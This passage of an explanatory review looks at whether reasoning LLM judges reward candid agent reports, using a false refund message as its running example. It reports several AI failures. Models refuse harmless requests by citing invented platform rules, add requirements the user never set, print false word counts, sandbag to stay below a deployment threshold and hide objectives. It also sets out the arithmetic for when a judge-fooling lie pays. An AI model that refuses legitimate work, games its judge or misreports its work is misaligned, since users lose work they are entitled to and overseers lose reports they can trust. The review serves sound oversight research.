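| Changed the verdict after seeing the corrected labels | 81% | 80% | 14% |

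Labels shifted verdicts by 42 points under the plain protocol and 64 points under structured chain of thought, but had almost no effect under Proof-Before-Preference. The shift was larger with structured chain of thought mainly because judges using that prompt declared so many ties without labels. With labels, they still chose the favored summary less often than judges using the plain prompt did.

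The results for swapped labels are harder to interpret. According to the main text, judges using the plain protocol barely followed these labels, but according to the appendix they followed them strongly. The appendix is probably right, since judges that had ignored the swapped labels would have had little reason to change their verdicts when they saw the corrected ones. The reported changes in explanations under labels, about 0.75 to 0.81, also look wrong, because they imply that explanations of the same verdict pointed in roughly opposite directions.

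### What confident wording did

To test the effect of confidence, the study rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. The ranges cover the five judges.

| Effect of confident wording | Plain verdict | Structured chain of thought | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the confident summary | 4 to 11 points | 8 to 14 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Outcome anchoring | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0 to 0.15 |
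| Change in explanation when the verdict stayed the same | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| Explanations matching the cue | 48% to 67% | 50% to 70% | 18% to 26% |

Adding redundant text to one summary had almost the same effects. The shifts were 4 to 11 points with plain verdicts, 9 to 14 with structured chain of thought, and 0 to 2 with Proof-Before-Preference.

The structured prompt, as printed, asks for the verdict before the explanation, just as the plain prompt does, although the description of the method mentions notes and scores before the verdict. If the judges followed the prompt, the structured protocol tested the effect of giving a judge a list of criteria, and only Proof-Before-Preference made the judge write its reasons first. The experiment would then favor reasoning first, even though these results seem to suggest that reasoning makes a judge more vulnerable to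 confidence unless the judge has to lock its evidence.

Proof-Before-Preference also had an advantage because the summaries were similar. A judge that called every pair a tie would get perfect results on all the verdict measures, and judges using this protocol called ties 89% of the time even without labels. Ties don't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because among the few pairs these judges decided, summary 1 won 51% of the time without labels and 52% with them. The study doesn't give the same breakdown for confident wording, and it reports no confidence intervals.

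A protocol that produces mostly ties would be of little use for rewarding candor, because the model in training learns nothing from a comparison in which the false and candid refund messages tie. To reward candor, Proof-Before-Preference would have to keep confident wording from swaying the judge between equivalent answers and still separate messages that differ in honesty. In the study, judges chose language-model summaries over much worse ones from traditional programs at least 97% of the time, but the study doesn't state which protocol they used.

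### The refund messages under a locked procedure

Here is how the procedure might work for the kettle refund if the judge has the log and takes accurate notes. The criteria come from the study, but the notes and scores are invented.

| Criterion | False message | Candid message |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claims the refund is "on its way", but line 4 shows no refund: **0** | "Rejected it twice" matches lines 2 and 3: **5** |
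| Completeness | Leaves out both errors: **2** | Gives the cause and the next step: **5** |
| Conciseness | Two short sentences: **5** | Slightly longer: **4** |
| Fluency | Clear and friendly: **5** | Clear and polite: **5** |
| **Total** | **12** | **19** |

The note about line 4 is already there when the judge scores the messages, and the judge can't replace it with "clear and reassuring". This should make rationalization harder.

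But the judge might have leaned toward the false message while taking notes. For accuracy, it could cite line 1 of the log and write that the message gives the right amount, $84. For completeness, it could write that the message answers the request and gives an arrival date. The false message might then get 20 points, and the candid one 16 if the judge notes under completeness that the customer still has no refund. Every quotation in these notes is real, and the scores follow from them, but the judge has left out the evidence that the message is false.

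In the study, the judge could already see the labels and the confident wording when it wrote its notes. A developer can hide the labels at that stage, but tone is harder to remove because it is part of the message. The developer could also have the judge list every claim about the agent's work and, for each, cite a log line that supports or contradicts it, or say that there is none. The judge then can't skip "your refund is on its way" just because the amount is correct. Another judge could check the list for missing claims.

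A developer could also give the notes to a separate judge that never sees the messages, so that judge would have to decide from the notes alone. The printed version of Proof-Before-Preference includes the full texts along with an instruction to use only the notes, so it may rely on the judge following that instruction.

With this arrangement, researchers could easily test whether the scores depend on the notes. They could edit one note to state that line 4 shows a completed refund, leave the others alone, and see whether the scores change. To find out whether tone biases the notes, they could write confident and hesitant versions of the false message and count how often the judge cites line 4 for each. If it cites the line in 90% of its notes on the hesitant version but only 60% on the confident one, locking the notes would preserve the bias.

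### Training a judge on its reasons

Another approach keeps the same procedure but changes the judge's reward during training. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward the judge both for correct verdicts and for giving the reasons that people gave.

They start with HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people explain their choices. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds the 100-character limit". The judge lists its own reasons before its verdict, and another model rates from 0 to 1 how well each human reason matches one of the judge's. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single vague statement can't earn credit for several points. The measure, rationale consistency, is:

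rationale consistency = average over all comparisons of (total match score / number of human reasons)

In one comparison, a user wants advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the response that people preferred. o3's reasons include that the other response breaks the limit and leaves out the game's name, and they match three of the four human reasons. o3-mini's reasons match none. It cites the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. Crediting a response for claiming to meet the limit is similar to crediting a refund message for claiming that the refund went through.

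Even the best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4 across 1,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues call a judge "deceptively aligned" if it reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, but their results don't show intent to deceive.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measure the same problem more directly. Gemini 3 Pro compares a judge's rationale with a reference explanation and decides whether it identifies the main reasons for the preference. They then calculate:

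spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a mismatched rationale / all correct verdicts

If a judge gives the right verdict in 80 of 100 comparisons but its rationale doesn't match in 20 of those 80, its spurious correctness is 25%. Only 60 of its 100 judgments have both the right verdict and a matching rationale.

Judges trained to reason did not always do well. On HelpSteer3, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model had a spurious correctness rate of 59.0%, and two RM-R1 judges had rates of 50.7% and 32.9%. The table compares the rates for the ordinary and thinking versions of four models. PPE-Preference is another set of human preferences.

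| Model, without → with thinking | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5 → 11.7% | 10.3 → 3.4% | 19.6 → 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 → 12.5% | 9.4 → 5.1% | 14.5 → 8.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.8 → 34.9% | 27.4 → 19.3% | 44.8 → 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 29.5% | 13.9 → 18.9% | 24.0 → 26.2% |

Thinking was associated with better reasons in three of the four models and worse reasons in DeepSeek-V3.2. But a mismatch doesn't prove that a rationale is wrong, since there can be several good reasons to prefer an answer. Lai and colleagues reply that the strongest models rarely have mismatches, which suggests that most comparisons have a clear main reason. It could also mean that strong models tend to give the same reasons as Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest mismatch rate, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, but it had written the references it was compared with.

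### What the extra reward changes

Lai and colleagues give a judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and its reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues multiply a verdict score of 0 or 1 by a score for the list of reasons:

reason score = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / number of human reasons

Precision at a given reason is the share of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, that match people's reasons. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so the score is (1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.42. If the first and second had matched instead, the score would have been 0.5, because the formula gives a higher score when matching reasons come earlier in the list.

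Both groups also trained judges on verdicts alone for comparison.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

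Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in three of the four rows, even though it improved the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%. Wang and colleagues also found that this training raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. When they rewarded the reasons too, such praise almost disappeared.

Rewarding reasons also improved the verdicts. The larger of Wang and colleagues' two judges was 84.9% accurate on RM-Bench when trained on verdicts alone and 87.1% accurate when its reasons were also rewarded. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, math and coding problems, its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. Better reasons seem to help most where a judge can check something.

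Models trained with these judges also improved, though modestly. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, which an AI judge scores, a model trained with Wang and colleagues' judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Lai and colleagues found average gains of about 2 points across eight tests over models trained with verdict-only judges, for both judge sizes, but the model trained with the smaller R-Align judge did worse on one test of instruction following.

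They also found that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how useful it would be for training. The Reward Reasoning Model and an untrained Qwen3 14B had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, but the model trained with the Reward Reasoning Model got much worse while its reward kept rising. Across the judges they tested, the share of judgments with both the right verdict and matching reasons correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's performance, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, some of which they had trained to do well on the stricter measure, and none of the tests measured candor.

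A matching rationale still doesn't show that the judge based its verdict on it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts began to contradict its reasoning. Multiplying the two scores penalizes such contradictions, but a judge could learn to produce a good verdict and good reasons without basing the verdict on the reasons. Neither group edited the reasons to see whether the verdict changed.

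### Whose reasons does the judge learn?

Training on reasons can make good honesty labels more effective. Suppose the labels correctly favor the candid refund message in 100 comparisons. A judge picks that message 80 times, 40 because the log shows a failed refund and 40 because the message sounds humble. Verdict-only training rewards all 80 judgments. With reference reasons based on the log, R-Align would reward only the 40 that mention the failed refund. This would discourage a preference for apologies even if the set contained no successful refunds.

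The same method could do harm if the label is biased. If people preferred the false message because it was clear and reassuring, a judge would have to give those reasons to earn the full reward. A judge that mentioned the failed refund but still chose the false message would get credit for its verdict under verdict-only training, but might get nothing under R-Align because its reasons conflict with the reference. R-Align would therefore discourage the judge from mentioning the log.

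This is a bigger problem if people dislike expressed doubt. Zhou and colleagues' preference data and EMBER's human grading give only weak evidence that people generally dislike hedging. But where annotators mark down an answer for a useful admission of doubt, a judge trained to agree with their reasons would learn to do the same.

Wang and colleagues also leave out some support for candor when they process human reasons, because they instruct GPT-5 to keep only criticisms. Under those instructions, GPT-5 would keep complaints that a response makes an unsupported claim or refuses to commit to an answer, but drop praise for honestly admitting a limit.

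In one of their examples, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One response speculates that Geoffrey Howe may have described himself as "mesmerized" by her. The other admits that it doesn't know of a Geoffrey Hurd and reports no sources for the hypnosis claim about Howe. People preferred the second response, but the final list of reasons contains only criticisms of the first, so a judge can match the whole list without crediting the second for admitting ignorance. DeepSeek-R1 chose the speculative response and criticized the other for claiming ignorance. Training on this list would correct that verdict, but wouldn't directly teach the judge why the admission was good.

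The judge's instructions are another obstacle because they tell it to predict which response expert annotators will favor, using any criteria it chooses. A developer who wanted the judge to follow an honesty rubric would have to replace those instructions and probably collect new reasons too.

R-Align's reference reasons are sometimes rationalizations. For two of its three benchmarks and most of its training data, Gemini received the label first and had to explain why the labeled answer was better. Its instructions were to cite important differences, such as accuracy, and to use tone, brevity or formatting only if it found none. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the comments of three human reviewers and had to agree with the majority. These references may often be sensible, but they can't show that a label is wrong.

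For candor, researchers would need reference reasons that come from the facts instead of the label. Task logs could supply them, for example "line 4 shows no refund, so the message makes a false claim". The trained judge would then have to prefer the candid message when the refund failed and the cheerful one when it went through. It should also do so on tasks unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this could be difficult. Rationale consistency rose by 12 points on the kind of data the judge had trained on, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing.

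### A second model that checks the verdict

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, leave the judge unchanged and add a smaller model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. The detector reads the question, the answers, the judge's name and choice, and definitions of four biases. It then writes an analysis and decides whether the choice was biased. If so, the judge reads the analysis and chooses again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

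To train the detector, Yang and colleagues gave judges pairs of original and altered questions. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. A teacher model wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the researchers kept about 1,670 analyses that reached the correct conclusion.

The test closest to candor varied the sentiment of answers. GPT-4o rewrote multiple-choice science answers so that the correct one sounded gloomy and the wrong ones cheerful, without changing their meaning. One example pairs "Unfortunately, Paris merely serves as the capital of France" with an enthusiastic claim that the capital is Madrid. Across eight judges, the rewriting lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and an 8-billion-parameter detector recovered 8.5 of them. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 91.8% to 82.4% and recovered only to 85.2%. But a gloomy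 answer doesn't necessarily express uncertainty, and Yang and colleagues didn't test weakeners or false claims of success.

The detector's reasoning improved GPT-4o's scores. In a test where the correct math answer was very short, GPT-4o scored 71.6% on its own, 76.4% when told only whether the detector had found bias, and 91.2% when given the full analysis. On the sentiment questions, it scored 82.4%, 83.2% and 85.2% in the same three conditions.

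Removing bias doesn't explain all of the gains. In the math test, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 47% of the time when both answers showed their working. Cutting the right answer down to its final number lowered accuracy to 20%, but the detector raised it to 92%. If the detector had removed only the bias against short answers, accuracy should have returned to about 47%. The detector must also have helped the judge find the right answer, either by checking the math or by pointing the judge toward the short answer, which was always correct in this test.

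A detector trained only on failed refunds could learn a similar shortcut and object whenever the judge chose the cheerful message. Yang and colleagues found this problem in a detector trained on yes-or-no labels without written analysis. It got every case wrong on math questions where the longer answer was always correct. The detector trained on written analyses did much better, which suggests that reasoning can protect against some shortcuts.

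To work for candor, the detector would need to flag confident messages that the log contradicts but not those it supports. Even then, the judge wouldn't be deciding from its own reasons, because the reasons would come from the detector. If the detector wrongly flags a candid message as evasive, the judge may reverse a correct verdict.

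## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge?

When developers train a model against a reasoning judge, the model may learn to tell lies that the judge fails to detect. In the most thorough experiment so far, reasoning judges prevented the failures that other judges caused, but the models got high scores by refusing ordinary requests and giving false reasons for it. The judges had no honesty rubric, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge rewards candor. OpenAI has tried giving the model a separate reward for admitting what it did wrong.

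### When candor pays

Suppose an agent has failed a task and can either report the failure or claim success. Let q be the probability that the judge believes the false claim. The claim earns a score of S if the judge believes it and C if the judge catches it, and an honest report earns H. On average, candor earns more when:

H > qS + (1 − q)C

Solving for q gives a limit on how often the judge can believe the false claim before lying pays:

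q < (H − C) / (S − C)

The corrected refund rubric gives half of its points if the log shows that the customer got the refund. The candid message scores 0.5. A judge that believes the false message marks every criterion as met and gives it 1, while a judge that catches it gives it 0.2. The candid message has the higher expected score if q, the probability that the judge believes the false message, is below (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 37.5%. With the gate, which gives 0 to any report caught in a false claim, the limit rises to 50%.

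| How often the judge believes the false message | Average score of the false message, no gate | Average score of the false message, with gate | Score of the candid message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 45% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If a direct-scoring judge accepts the false message as true 60% of the time, reasoning has to lower that figure by more than 10 points with the gate, or more than 22.5 points without it, before candor earns the model more reward than lying. Lowering it to 55% would make the judge more accurate, but the model would still get more reward by lying.

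Reasoning can also change H. If the judge's rationale criticizes the candid message for leaving the customer with a chore and H drops to 0.35, the limit with the gate falls from 50% to 35%. The limit also depends on the training algorithm. In a GRPO group with one false message and one candid one, only the order of their scores matters, so training favors lying on average whenever q is above 50%, with or without the gate.

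### The model can change what it claims

A developer can't measure q once and rely on it, because training changes the model's claims. Suppose a judge accepts "Your refund is on its way" as true 30% of the time and a version with an invented reference number 70% of the time. If the model starts out using both equally often, q is 50%. Training makes the second version more common, so q rises toward 70% even though the judge hasn't changed.

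Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, measured such a rise on school math problems. Wang trained small models on verdicts from judges that had no answer key and did not reason before judging. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 16% at the start to 47% late in training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 45% to 99%. The model's accuracy on new problems stayed at 33% with the larger judge and fell to 9% with the smaller one. The larger judge accepted one solution that was right until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

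Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end of it. Reasoning should therefore help if it makes a judge more accurate, but even the best of these judges became much easier to fool.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that the order in which a judge works greatly affects how many wrong answers it accepts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from its own verdicts on its math answers, which it had to give without reasoning at length. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then gave the judge new instructions and tested it on a sample of the trained model's answers. When told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to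 write down its own answer before comparing, although it could see the model's answer in both cases.

Zhou also trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched the judge's own. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming problems, writing its own solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge easier to fool.

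The equivalent for the refund would be to have the judge read the log and write down whether the refund went through before it considers the agent's message. That should make it harder for a confident message to influence the judge's view of the facts. But both studies tested wrong math answers, not false reports about work, and most reports have no single correct wording to match.

### Small judges and a reference judge

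Liu and colleagues compared judges with and without reasoning on general instructions, which have no answer key. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, as a reference judge whose scores they treated as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores, using about 164,000 scored examples.

The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned only the scores. The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and first learned to imitate the reference judge's thinking as well. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

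reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A prediction that was off by 3 points earned 0.89, and an invalid score earned −1. This stage mainly taught the judges to stop producing malformed output.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tracked the scores that the training judge and the reference judge gave to the models' answers to 1,000 new instructions. If the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's score falls, the model is exploiting weaknesses in the training judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

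Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually did this. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their reference scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing drift from the starting model, at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, but this did not prevent the decline either.

Both scores rose for models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. The reference scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Models trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, did better for a while than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but their reference scores later declined too.

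### High scores for false excuses

The sudden improvement came from deception. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, cited a made-up platform rule as the reason, and added an assessment praising its own refusal.

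The reference judge reasoned before scoring and was still fooled by this strategy. In one example, its written reasoning shows that it took the invented rule as real, approved of the refusal for giving a reason and offering alternatives, and gave it a 9. Its instructions had told it to look for content designed to win a high score and to mark it down severely. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target this strategy, but the judge still missed it.

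The judge's reasoning does support its verdict, so this isn't quite the rationalization hypothesis. If the rule had existed, a polite refusal would have been correct. The judge went wrong by taking the rule from the text it was supposed to be evaluating. Reasoning for longer doesn't help much if the judge never checks whether the rule exists.

The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compared each model's responses with a baseline model's. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software engineering and math.

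Another Llama model, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where it was level with o3. The model made the other response look incomplete by adding requirements that the user had never set and that its own response met. For the hard prompts, the benchmark instructs the judge to write its own answer before judging, much like the rule that worked so well for Zhou. This evidently wasn't enough here, where the judge had to weigh two open-ended responses and couldn't just check whether an answer matched its own.

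### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what produced the high reference scores. In the table, agreement is how closely a judge matches the reference judge on a test set, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training models with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
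| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High reference scores |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High reference scores |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than at medium effort |
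| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |

Agreement was a poor predictor of training results. The judge with the highest agreement, a non-reasoning judge given rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each instruction, still led to reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had lower agreement than either version of the 14-billion-parameter judge, but models trained with it scored far higher with the reference judge.

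Reasoning judges that weren't trained to imitate the reference judge's thinking led to the same kind of reward hacking as non-reasoning judges, even though skipping that stage lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than a point. More thinking also helped. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982.

One explanation for these results is that longer reasoning blocks cruder tricks, so the model has to find tricks that also fool stronger judges. Another is that the small judges picked up the reference judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so the same tricks worked on both. The judges trained without imitation also reasoned but failed, which favors the second explanation. But GPT-4.1's mistakes suggest that these weaknesses aren't unique to gpt-oss-120b. Under either explanation, the high scores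 from the reference judge don't show that the answers improved.

### What false excuses mean for candor

In its refusals, the Llama model truthfully admitted that it hadn't written the essay but lied about why. An agent could do the same with the refund by writing, "I couldn't issue your refund because our policy excludes kettles." A criterion that credits any admission of failure would reward this message, even though the refund needed a manager's approval, according to the log. An honesty rubric therefore has to check the stated reason as well as the outcome.

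The incentive inequality also applies to excuses. A judge that accepted the false excuse gave it up to 9 points, probably more than a fairly weak model would have earned for an honest attempt at the essay. If declining can earn a top score, training gives the model little incentive to try the task or to admit that its attempt is poor.

But the experiment doesn't show that reasoning judges reward dishonesty when told to credit honesty. The scoring instructions mentioned whether a response "honestly" carried out the user's request, but they had no criteria for accurate statements about limits or failures. The judges also had no list of the platform's real rules to compare with the invented one. With such a list and an honesty rubric, a reasoning judge might easily have caught the excuse. Researchers could test this by repeating the training with the list and counting the false excuses under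 each kind of judge.

### A separate reward for confessing

A developer can also make candor the higher-reward choice by raising H, the reward for an honest report, instead of lowering q. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of this in which a model writes a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the stated and implied instructions that the answer should have followed and assesses whether the answer followed each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.

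A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task undetected doesn't lose any reward by confessing. The method also doesn't require labels that show whether the model followed its instructions, so developers can use it on tasks where they don't know the right answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as hallucinating or exploiting flawed tests. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI describes this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. For example, if it broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.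 Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought.

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that the misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to claim to be unsure. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, because it seldom confessed falsely even before training.

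OpenAI doesn't state in either account whether the confession judge reasons before scoring. The results are evidence for separating the two rewards, but not for or against reasoning judges.

### Why an admission is easier to verify

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even if the judge is easy to fool. They imagine a hard programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of writing code that passes the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the reward model. Cheating pays in the answer. In the confession, the model can deny having cheated, which might also work 50% of the time, or it can admit it and show how. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, candor pays when:

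p > q

Here p is the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission, and q is the probability that it accepts a false denial. Barak and colleagues expect p to be high because the model has information about what it did and can point to the evidence. The judge then only has to check one specific claim. To verify a denial, it would have to check the answer for every possible flaw.

In the refund case, the confession might read, "I told the customer the refund was on its way, but line 4 of the log shows no refund." A judge can confirm this by checking that one line. Even a judge that would believe the original message half the time should accept the confession almost every time.

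OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to print false word counts after its sentences. As training went on, the judge got worse at noticing answers that broke the rule, but the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted almost every failure. In one confession, it acknowledged that it had labeled its sentences with word counts and that the first one didn't have 12 words.

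This is good evidence that a judge can reward honest reports even if it is easy to fool. The case is favorable, though, because anyone can check a word count once the model points out the sentence.

### When a denial is safer

The argument about verification covers admissions, but a model can also claim that it has nothing to admit, and checking that claim is about as hard as checking the answer itself. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a test, and that a judge would discover this unaided only 1% of the time but would misunderstand and reject an accurate confession 5% of the time. With the scoring above, staying silent earns an average of 0.99 and confessing earns 0.95.

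A penalty for leaving something out could reverse this, but it would have to be large. If the judge deducts P points when it discovers an omission, silence earns 0.99 − 0.01P, so confessing earns more only if P is greater than 4, which is four times the reward for a good confession. A penalty that size would also fall on models that honestly overlooked a mistake.

A model that reports whatever the judge will believe gets at least as much reward as one that reports the truth. Honesty has an advantage because the model can't reliably predict which lies will work but can usually prove what it did. That advantage should shrink as models get better at predicting their judges. A judge that reasons first might help by finding more of the omissions, which would lower q, or by following a complicated explanation that a quick judge would reject, which would raise p.

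Confessions also depend on what the model knows. OpenAI found that most missing confessions came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that takes an "ok" from a tool as proof of a refund will sincerely report success in both its answer and its confession.

Training improved the model's confessions on most of Barak and colleagues' tests, but they appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had learned that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers without explaining that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, but for a developer, the motive is the most important part of the confession. The researchers also acknowledge that a model might answer honestly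 about the problems it is asked about and leave out those nobody thought to ask about.

### The customer still gets the false message

Confessions reveal dishonesty to the developer but don't prevent it. If a judge rewards the false refund message, the agent can send it to the customer, confess to the developer and collect both rewards. Confessing doesn't change the inequality for the message itself. OpenAI presents the method as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, and a developer could use it to find criteria that reward false claims.

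Lowering the answer's reward whenever the model confesses would undo the separation that makes confessing safe. If a successful lie earns 1 point and the model loses that point by confessing, a confession reward of 1 no longer leaves it better off than not confessing.

Another concern is that training a model to confess changes the same weights that produce its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. It instead trains the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is turned on only for the report. Training the adapter therefore can't make the model's ordinary answers worse or better.

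Sharing weights might help if honesty learned in one setting carries over to others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to admit factual mistakes, then questioned models that had hidden objectives. The answers almost perfectly identified which models had such objectives, with an F1 of 0.98. A model without the training lied, and the F1 was 0. This is encouraging, but it shows only that honesty can spread from one kind of self-report to another, not that it spreads to the messages customers read.
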